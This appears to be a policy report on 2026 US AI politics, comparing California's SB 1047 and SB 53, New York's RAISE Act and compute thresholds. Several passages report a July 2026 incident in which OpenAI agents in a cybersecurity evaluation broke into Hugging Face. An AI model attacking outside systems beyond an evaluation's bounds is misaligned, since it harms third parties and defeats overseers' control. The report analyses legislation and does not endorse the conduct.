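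The losses also don't show that voters rejected the industry's views on AI, because voters seldom heard those views. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, found that the two big networks' advertisements largely avoided AI. One ad, described by The Texas Tribune (2026), called its candidate a "MAGA warrior" and referred only to technology investment that would "defeat China". Another industry-friendly group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent $810,000 on Senator Susan Collins, who lost. She had co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium on state AI laws, so her defeat is little evidence that voters opposed preemption.

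Super PAC money influences legislators mainly as a threat. Legislators who expect a super PAC to end their careers may drop a bill before the group spends anything, but a super PAC with a poor election record is less of a threat. The spending can also backfire. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that industry-backed groups had made AI a more visible issue, which a business lobby should avoid, according to Culpepper's argument.

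### Was it an AI election?

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took this as evidence that the issue mattered a great deal. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

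How much voters appear to care about AI and data centres depends heavily on how a poll asks. Lundry (2026) notes in *Data Center Doldrums* that voters in the NBC poll could name several factors, and that about 90% named each of government corruption and the cost of living. In an OpenAI-funded survey that asked for the single most important issue, 3% chose data centres. In post-election polling by the Republican firm Cygnal, AI ranked last among the factors that drove people's votes, at 1%.

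The survey that OpenAI funded also included an experiment in which a random half of respondents were asked how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". The other half were first asked whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only those who said yes were asked how much. The share saying "a lot" or "some" fell to 33%. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but both halves took the same survey, so the 24-point gap comes from how the question was asked. If NBC's 56% fell in the same proportion, it would be about 32%.

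Reason fairly replies to the low figures that nobody would have named data centres as their top issue in 2024, and that people who worry about them worry mainly about electricity prices, which pollsters record under the cost of living. But it also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the subject no longer set the parties apart.

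CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area and still voted Republican. The issue had limited salience for these voters, despite their strong opinions about it.

Local ballots let voters act on that opinion without abandoning their party. Lundry tracked 47 measures, and the side that wanted to restrict data centres won 46. Most news reports used a narrower count, in which that side won 40 of 41. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the rezoning of land for a project that had reportedly already collapsed.

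The restrictive side averaged 79% in votes on specific projects but only 51% on procedural rules whose text never mentioned data centres. Frontier safety bills consist almost entirely of procedures, such as audits, filings and reviews, so advocates should be careful about treating the large wins in project votes as support for those bills.

A proposal's feasibility may depend less on what moved voters than on what candidates believed would move them. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) cites an NPR analysis that found more than $45 million had been spent on advertisements mentioning data centres by early September. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of new projects as the election approached. Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, argues in *Voters want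 rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed AI guardrails. If enough of her colleagues agree, the bill's chances improve, whether or not the exit polls support that view.

### Did the July incident change anyone's mind?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The attack could have been the scandal that Wilson's policy entrepreneurs need.

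Congress became more interested in strong measures afterwards, including a power to block unsafe models, which Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar discussed that autumn. But the timing doesn't establish the cause, because data centres, jobs and an approaching election were also adding to the pressure for such measures. A ChinaTalk interviewer listed "models on the loose" alongside open-weight releases and data centre protests when explaining why AI had become so much more salient.

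Better evidence would be a legislator who opposed a blocking power before July, supported one afterwards and gave the break-in as the reason. Cruz comes closest, since he had led the fight for the moratorium in 2025. But the Thune draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which Cruz already wanted, so he may have been willing to concede more to get that. Schiff had been studying AI for years before he introduced his licensing bill. The break-in probably made blocking powers easier to discuss, but there is little sign that it won votes for them.

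### Leicht's warning about attention

Even when attention moves legislators, it may produce bad rules. In *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), Leicht argues that once an AI issue becomes prominent, its fate depends much more on the economy, the news and whatever else people are angry about than on the merits of the policy. Politicians attach AI to the causes they already have. His example is a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which he considers so incoherent that its would-be supporters defend it only as a way to "send a message".

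His advice depends on how precise a policy has to be. Large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs can't pass without public pressure, so its supporters should prepare good versions before the pressure arrives. Public anger is also effective at stopping proposals, as the moratorium fight showed. But he thinks a badly designed frontier safety law could be worse than none, so he would keep that subject out of campaigns and let experts and companies work out a compromise. He warns that if companies refuse to compromise, advocates will turn to raising public attention and the companies will end up with harsher rules.

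Culpepper's findings are a reason for doubt, because business usually does best in quiet negotiations. Leicht answers that the pro-regulation side has money and good connections in Washington, unlike small charities fighting big tobacco. The 2026 spending figures support his claim about money. He also admits that he is troubled by the democratic objection to keeping voters out of the decision for a while.

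It is less clear that anyone can keep attention low. Leicht thinks the two sides' political spending could help, and in 2026 the largest networks did mostly leave AI out of their advertisements. Voters still became angry about data centres. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns that year, said in a post-election webinar that people "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt they were losing control of a world that was changing too fast. A politician who wants to please these voters can promise to stop a local data centre, which is much easier to explain than an audit requirement but does nothing to make a frontier model safer.

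## Why did California's governor veto one frontier AI bill and sign the next?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two California bills on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Few AI bills can be compared this closely, though much besides the text changed in that year.

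### What SB 53 left out

SB 1047 would have held developers responsible for how dangerous their models were, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish a safety plan and follow it. The table compares the text Newsom vetoed, from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), with the enacted text, from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
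|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Adopt one before training, follow it, publish a redacted copy | Publish one and follow it |
| Testing | Test before release and keep records that let others repeat the tests | Publish summaries of risk assessments on release |
| Release | None if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No restriction |
| Shutdown | Be able to halt training and every copy the developer controls | No duty |
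| Audits | An outside audit every year from 2026 | No duty, but the plan must cover the use of outside assessors |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; the state can sue for damages | No such duty; civil penalties only |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protects all employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on these risks | Protects employees who work on these risks |
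| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047's central provision would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing a permit, but the attorney general could have sued them for judging it badly.

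The penalties differ more than the table suggests. For a model whose training compute cost $500 million, SB 1047 allowed a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. SB 53 allows up to $1 million. But SB 1047 reserved those penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while SB 53 lets the state penalise a company just for failing to publish its plan.

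SB 53 also covers fewer companies. Both bills applied to models above a compute threshold, but most of SB 53's duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But unlike the vetoed bill, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that they use internally and that outsiders may never see.

### Both bills had the votes

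The California State Assembly voted 48 to 16 for SB 1047, according to its *Assembly Journal* (2024). Seven of the 16 opponents were Democrats, including Evan Low, who represented part of Silicon Valley. The state Senate approved the final text 30 to 9, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

SB 53 passed the Assembly by 59 to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. It received 11 more votes in the Assembly than the stronger bill that was vetoed, and one fewer in the Senate. An analyst who looked only at the Senate votes would have seen little difference between the two bills.

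LegiScan also lists a 37–0 Senate vote for SB 53 in May 2025, but the bill did not yet include the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. The Assembly added those later, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. When senators voted on the bill with those duties in September, eight opposed it.

Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1047 fell six votes short in the Assembly, while SB 53 reached two-thirds in both chambers. The difference probably mattered little to Newsom, because the legislature had not overridden a governor in more than four decades. He was the veto player in both years, so any account of the two outcomes has to explain why his decision changed.

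### The fight over SB 1047

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047. The fullest inside account of their campaign is on the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author relied on anonymous supporters who wanted to tell their side of the story. It is the losing side's account, and some details need correcting, including the vote counts it gives (49–15 and 29–9).

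According to this account, the bill began as a bargain that combined the safety groups' wish list with that of Economic Security, which wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who could not afford their own. Elon Musk later endorsed the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose letter to the governor seemed to focus mainly on AI copying its members' voices and taking their work. In a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%.

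OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Musk's company xAI supported it. The blog counts Anthropic as a supporter once Wiener had accepted some of the company's suggestions, but Anthropic's letter to Newsom said only that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, and that it was not certain of this. Venture capitalists, above all Andreessen Horowitz, ran the loudest campaign against the bill. *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) also describes intense lobbying by the tech industry, so the evidence of that lobbying doesn't come only from the bill's supporters.

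Opposition from members of Congress was more unusual. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, represented San Francisco and opposed a bill by Scott Wiener, the city's own state senator. Her statement and a letter from other members both cited Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had written that the bill would harm open-source AI. Astral Codex Ten speculates that Pelosi was motivated by her share portfolio or her daughter's rivalry with Wiener for her seat, but offers little evidence for either. Her opposition made it easier for a Democratic governor to reject a bill that most Democratic legislators had supported.

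The blog attributes the veto to favours Newsom owed. The investor Ron Conway gave $200,000 to help him survive a 2021 recall election and reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. That shows Conway had access, but not that he changed Newsom's mind. The author admits he doesn't fully understand why Conway opposed the bill.

### The reasons Newsom gave

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and might need to act alone if Congress did nothing. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

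SB 53 fails the first two of these tests at least as badly. It still selects models by the computation used to train them, and its revenue limit exempts more developers than SB 1047 did. Its requirements don't depend on whether a company deploys its model in a hospital or a video game. According to the act, smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and the legislature may then need another law. If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it ignored small models, he should have vetoed SB 53 too.

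His demand for evidence is the only stated reason that can explain both decisions. Just after the veto, he set up an expert panel, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, and appointed Li to it. The panel published its final report in June 2025. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations" and is "much narrower than its predecessor".

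Veto messages are public justifications, so an analyst should check them against what the same person later signs. Advocates who took the governor's veto message literally might have spent 2025 drafting rules for small models in high-risk uses, which would have been a serious mistake.

### How Wiener got SB 53 through

After the veto, some supporters warned the industry that the next bill would be harsher because they would write it with unions and other critics of technology. Dean Ball, a prominent opponent of SB 1047 who later advised the White House on AI, urged the bill's supporters to break it into pieces and suggested audits, whistleblower protections and transparency. SB 53 ended up much closer to Ball's advice than to the harsher bill. Encode and Economic Security stayed on as sponsors, and the Secure AI Project joined them.

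Wiener kept the bill small until the panel had reported, then added the transparency requirements in the summer. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* found that the panel's recommendations mostly mirrored what Newsom had vetoed but lacked any serious discussion of legal liability. The bill originally included outside audits that would begin only in 2030. Legislators removed them about two weeks before the final votes and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

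Companies kept lobbying, but more quietly. Opponents now complained about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws instead of liability, and mostly did so in Wiener's office. This resembles the quiet politics that Culpepper described, in which businesses do best on details that voters ignore. The bill lost its audit requirement during this period, though nobody has shown which company, if any, got it removed.

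OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes a small part of this request. State officials may accept a federal standard in place of California's only for incident reports, and only if it is at least substantially equivalent.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, four days before the Assembly vote. Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, call the company "an early proponent", which is fair only in comparison with other developers. By then legislators had already cut the audits, so the endorsement can't explain the bill's content. Endorsing the bill was also easy for Anthropic, which already published a safety framework. The endorsement let Newsom say that a leading Californian developer wanted the law, but he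 could have made a similar argument in 2024, when Anthropic cautiously supported SB 1047.

### Which explanation fits best?

Newsom's political ambitions cannot by themselves explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the next. Transformer reported that he might run for president in 2028, that many Democratic voters distrusted AI companies, and that he needed the tech industry's money, but all of that was also true in 2024, when he vetoed the first bill. His ambitions may have led him to a different decision once the bill had changed, but in that case the change in the bill explains most of the difference.

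Weaker duties are a more plausible explanation. The second bill dropped liability, the provision opponents had attacked most fiercely. The weaker duties also help explain why the opposition was quieter, so an analyst should not count the two as separate causes. Opponents still had resources. OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic connections over the previous year, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president had just helped launch Leading the Future.

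The expert panel probably also helped. Newsom could present SB 53 as the product of a process he had started, and Li could hardly object that nobody had consulted AI researchers. But Newsom's decision to create the panel suggests he was already willing to sign something, since a governor who wanted no law would have had little reason to commission a blueprint for one.

Federal politics changed too. The veto message had pointed to forthcoming guidance from the Biden administration's US AI Safety Institute. By September 2025 Donald Trump was president, and the Senate had only recently removed the moratorium that would have made SB 53 unenforceable. Newsom's signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, justified state action by "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", but he had made nearly the same point when he vetoed SB 1047, so the missing framework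 doesn't explain why he treated the bills differently. A better argument is that by 2025 a Democratic governor could present an AI law as standing up to Washington. Transformer's account of the 2025 lobbying also mentions no member of Congress who tried to stop him.

Two cases are too few to show how much each of the five explanations contributed. They do disprove the claims that California's governor would not sign any frontier safety law, that a compute threshold would make such a law unacceptable to him, and that a large majority in the legislature guarantees a signature.

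The veto and the signing don't show how much Wiener had to give up. Newsom might have signed SB 53 even if it had required audits starting in 2030, but no one tested that. An adviser who concludes from California that only transparency bills can pass is assuming that Newsom would have rejected anything stricter than the version he signed.

### New York copies the compromise

New York is a third case, though not an independent one. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before the California legislature voted on the final version of SB 53. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) called the two bills similar. New York's was stricter in some ways. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for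 later ones.

Unlike Newsom, a New York governor can sign a bill after legislative leaders promise to pass agreed amendments in the next session. This gives the governor great influence over the wording, because the alternative is a veto. Governor Kathy Hochul used this option in December 2025. The amended law drops the ban on risky releases and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

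New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. The statute, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026), uses California's compute and revenue thresholds and defines a catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. But New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and requires large developers to register with a new state office.

This supports the view that weaker duties mattered more than political cover from experts. Hochul had no panel like Newsom's, but she removed much the same provisions from a bill that faced much the same opponents. However, SB 53 was already law by then, and copying it let her answer the complaint about conflicting state rules. Copying it may also have reduced the legal risk, since Trump had signed his order about a week earlier, threatening to sue states over their AI laws.

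Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states. Illinois also had a frontier safety law by June 2026, when Obernolte and Trahan proposed replacing the three existing state laws with national duties. Only three states had such laws, but two of them are among the largest, and the terms the laws shared became the starting point for a federal bill.

### Has SB 53 been enforced?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and an early test came in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), added that the state was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California laws.

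Bonta sued OpenAI in November. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and nuisance statute but not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law, so the suit may still rely partly on SB 53. But suing under the other two laws makes sense, because SB 53 provides only for civil penalties and Bonta also wanted a court order. SB 1047 would have let him seek an injunction and damages directly.

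SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to escape its monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Whether the attack met those conditions is debatable. SB 1047's definition required no injury. It covered a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

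The published plans may still be useful in court. Transformer suggested in 2025 that they would create a record of what counts as reasonable care, which judges and juries could use in later lawsuits. Having to publish more about its precautions also makes a company easier to accuse of misleading people. Bonta's complaint relies on a similar idea, alleging that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control, yet learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

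New York has no record of compliance yet, because the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul announced the new oversight office's first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By November, the attorney general had set up a separate enforcement team (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

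### Do weak laws lead to stronger ones?

Supporters of transparency bills often defend them as a first step. The reports these bills require may reveal problems that justify stricter rules, and the officials who read them become experts who can ask for more powers. Companies that already write safety plans have less to lose from a duty to let someone check those plans. Others worry that legislators will pass a modest law, claim to have dealt with AI and move on.

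New York is the best evidence for the hopeful view. In September 2026, six weeks before an election, Governor Hochul suggested that the state might need a "kill switch" for AI. Edwards (2026) connected this in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* to California's example and to Congress's failure to act. The idea resembles the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, which Wiener left out of SB 53. In late November, Emily Wilson (2026) reported in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* that Hochul had promised more AI regulation in her January address.

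A proposed sequel to the RAISE Act would go further than the original. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, and possibly limit the computing power that companies use. These proposals appeared before the original act had taken effect, so New York politicians were clearly still interested in AI after passing a transparency law.

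It is less clear that the RAISE Act caused the new proposals. No developer had yet been required to file a report under it, so the proposals could not have been a response to such reports. The Hugging Face attack and the public anger of 2026 could have led to them without any earlier law. The act may have helped by giving Albany a statute to amend and a group of officials with a reason to care about it. Neither Hochul's suggestion nor the sequel is law yet.

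Both states also exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so journalists and advocates can't use them to argue for stricter rules. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the reports every year, starting on 1 January 2027. On the same date, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions of who the law covers, but only the legislature can change them. SB 1047 would have required an agency to update the bill's thresholds by regulation every year.

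A weak law can block a stronger one more directly through preemption. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on independent auditing, among other things. If Congress passed it in that form, New York could probably still pursue a kill switch, but not the state-licensed audits in RAISE Act 2.0. The federal bill requires outside assessments only of "very large" developers, so New York could not extend audits to the rest.

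## Why do compute thresholds survive in law?

Wiener kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53, even though Newsom's veto message had objected to selecting models by size. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used the same number. By the summer of 2026, the threshold was in the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and in both federal texts that Obernolte and Trahan wrote. Over the same period, researchers described several ways for a powerful model to stay below the threshold.

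### Counting the operations

A developer trains a language model by showing it text in small pieces, called tokens, and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. This gives a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

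A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, therefore takes

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

This is just over the threshold. Training on 16 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under it, and users might not notice any difference between the two models. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters per token, training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

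Someone can estimate a model's training compute from the hardware without knowing the number of parameters or training tokens. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% capacity. They perform 2 × 10^19 operations per second and reach a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations in about ten weeks. So when a developer books the chips, it already knows roughly whether the model will exceed the threshold.

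### The same number with different additions

The table compares the main thresholds and the financial tests that drafters added to them. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model.

| Rule | Training compute above | Added financial test |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | None |
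| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Compute cost over $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning |
| RAISE Act as passed, 2025 | 10^26 | Compute cost over $100 million |
| SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Annual revenue over $500 million for most duties |
| RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | 10^26 | Annual revenue over $500 million for most duties |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | 10^26 | Annual revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties |
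| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years for many duties |

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, included a $100 million cost test that would have raised the bill's effective compute threshold as computing became cheaper. If a dollar buys 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. Once a dollar buys twice as many, the same run costs $50 million and falls outside the law, so the effective threshold doubles to 2 × 10^26 without a vote. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute number, but the bill fixed the dollar amount and adjusted it only for inflation.

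MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* pointed out that SB 53 had no threshold in dollars when Wiener turned it into a transparency bill in mid-2025. Legislators later added a revenue test. New York's amended RAISE Act then replaced its tests of compute cost with California's revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois adopted both of California's thresholds in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

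Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June federal draft had a revenue requirement even for ordinary "frontier developers", whom the state laws cover based on compute alone.

A revenue test misses a start-up that spends heavily before it has many customers. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, partly corrects this by counting spending. A company that spent $2 billion on AI and earned $60 million over three years would have only the lighter duties under SB 53 but would be a "large" developer under the FRONTIER Act. A laboratory that spent billions and sold nothing would avoid the heavier duties under both.

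### Why legislators like a number

A founder whose biggest model took 10^23 operations to train, a thousandth of the threshold, can see immediately that the law doesn't apply. Companies that only use or build on other developers' models are exempt too, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Banks, hospitals and most software firms therefore have little reason to lobby against a frontier bill, although a broad law on AI use would affect them all. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) presented the June federal draft's narrow scope as a way to avoid such opposition, after political obstacles had repeatedly stopped more comprehensive bills.

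Sponsors advertise the exemption for smaller developers. Obernolte said that the FRONTIER Act "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance. Supporters of SB 53 similarly wrote, in a California Legislature analysis, that the companies covered by the bill were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

Under California's definitions, universities depend more on the compute threshold than on the revenue test to stay outside the law, since a large research university takes in well over $500 million a year. That protection lasts only as long as they can't afford a training run of 10^26 operations. The original RAISE Act avoided this problem by excluding accredited universities engaged in academic research, as JD Supra noted.

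Compute is also measurable before release. A developer can fully test a model's capabilities only after building it, so a law based on capabilities alone would leave companies unsure whether they needed a safety plan until late in development. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows that the legislature valued early notice. When the state's technology department recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A capability test would do worse than compute on the first two criteria, so the department will probably recommend keeping a compute threshold.

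Outsiders have difficulty checking whether a model meets a compute threshold, because leading developers seldom publish their parameter and token counts. Brookings wrote that no existing model met California's threshold, while Shen and Lim counted three that met both the threshold and the revenue test. Brookings also estimated that five to eight companies fell under the law, which is hard to reconcile with its first claim, because the law covers only developers that have trained such a model or started to. A regulator with a subpoena could settle the question, but a journalist or a rival company probably couldn't.

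A threshold doesn't prevent all opposition from those it exempts. Venture capitalists fought SB 1047, although its $100 million threshold excluded nearly all the companies they fund. They may have expected some of those companies to grow past it, or worried about start-ups that build on larger developers' models.

Critics can even attack the number itself. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised President Trump on AI, warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). But a low threshold doesn't make a bill strict. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than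 the FRONTIER Act, whose threshold is ten times higher.

Sacks has a point that compute thresholds go out of date quickly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations in 2026, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If they are right, the compute threshold will exempt fewer and fewer companies, and small firms will have to rely on the financial tests for an exemption.

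### What the threshold misses

Compute is a reasonable guide to how capable a model is. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that a model's errors fall predictably as training compute grows, and that large amounts of compute are easy to measure and detect, partly because few companies make the chips. It also notes that developers can make training harder to detect by spreading it over many sites.

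But a model can be dangerous without being broadly capable. A model trained only on biological data could help someone design a pathogen, and training it could take a small fraction of the compute that a general chatbot needs. The 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for such models. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act dropped that threshold and cover only models trained on broad data for general purposes, so a specialised biology model is exempt whatever its size.

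Better training methods weaken the threshold further. If efficiency doubled every year, a level of ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in 2026, so models below the threshold would become more capable each year. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let a growing number of ordinary companies cross it. The threshold can therefore end up missing some dangerous models while covering some harmless ones.

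A developer can also use a large model's output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, which is called distillation. The RAISE Act as passed covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. California's definition has no such provision, and New York dropped its provision when it copied that definition.

A newer problem is heavy use of inference compute, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. Many models give better answers if they can work on a question for longer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that extra inference compute could make a model below the training threshold as powerful as one above it. He adds that many techniques stop helping after a certain point, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times more inference compute might be unable to make good use of most of it.

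*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes counting excess inference towards the training total. In its example, 1,000 times more inference than the efficient amount is equivalent to about 100 times more training. By that conversion, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations and run this way would count as 2 × 10^26 and exceed the threshold. The paper adds that evading a threshold this way may not be worthwhile, since it makes every answer more expensive. That should deter a company with millions of users, but perhaps not one that wants a few very good answers for its own research.

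By September 2026, no legislature had adopted anything similar. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold regimes and found that all of them triggered duties through training compute and none through inference. It still described thresholds as a useful first screen for models that might be dangerous.

### Which repairs the drafters chose

The New York State Senate's amended text, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer can't stay under it by calling the last part of training something else. But SB 53 appears to cover a company that fine-tunes someone else's model only if the company itself uses more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have covered such a company at 3 × 10^25.

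Capability tests have a limited role in American law. SB 53 requires large developers to define dangerous capabilities and assess their models for those capabilities, but compute and revenue thresholds determine which developers are covered. The EU AI Act is more flexible. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk based on other evidence, and a company whose model exceeds that threshold can argue that it poses no such risk.

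President Trump's June 2026 executive order set no compute threshold and let the director of the National Security Agency choose which models its reviews would cover, according to Crowell & Moring. Doing so was politically easy because the reviews are voluntary. If a binding law let one official decide its scope, every AI company would have a reason to lobby against it.

Legislators have also been reluctant to let agencies lower compute thresholds. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that earlier versions of the bill let California's attorney general update the definition of covered models, and that the final version did not. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that match catastrophic risk and account for advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the bill lets the Under Secretary only raise it.

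Most of these choices favor exemption. Drafters added revenue tests and a power to raise thresholds, but dropped the rules on distillation and biological models, the lower fine-tuning threshold and the attorney general's power. A wish to avoid new opponents explains this pattern better than technical difficulty does, because the dropped provisions were already in earlier texts. New York's wish to match California probably mattered too.

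Political convenience does less to explain why laws use compute at all. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests counting all the compute used to develop and deploy a model, and having cloud companies track large amounts of inference. The paper concedes that this would be more intrusive, because someone would have to learn what customers were using the compute for. The change would also give Amazon and Microsoft a new reason to oppose a bill, and a developer might not know before release whether the law covered its model. SB 1047 required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether customers intended to train a covered model, but SB 53 left this requirement out.

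Compute thresholds are therefore technically defensible as a first screen, but the number has stayed at 10^26 operations because that is politically easy, which has also discouraged lawmakers from covering what it misses. How much this matters depends on what the law does. Under a transparency law, a developer below the threshold doesn't have to publish a report. But the FRONTIER Act also uses the threshold to limit its emergency powers. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be able to help build a biological weapon, the Secretary of Commerce could not use those powers to suspend it.

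## Is licensing of frontier models out of reach?

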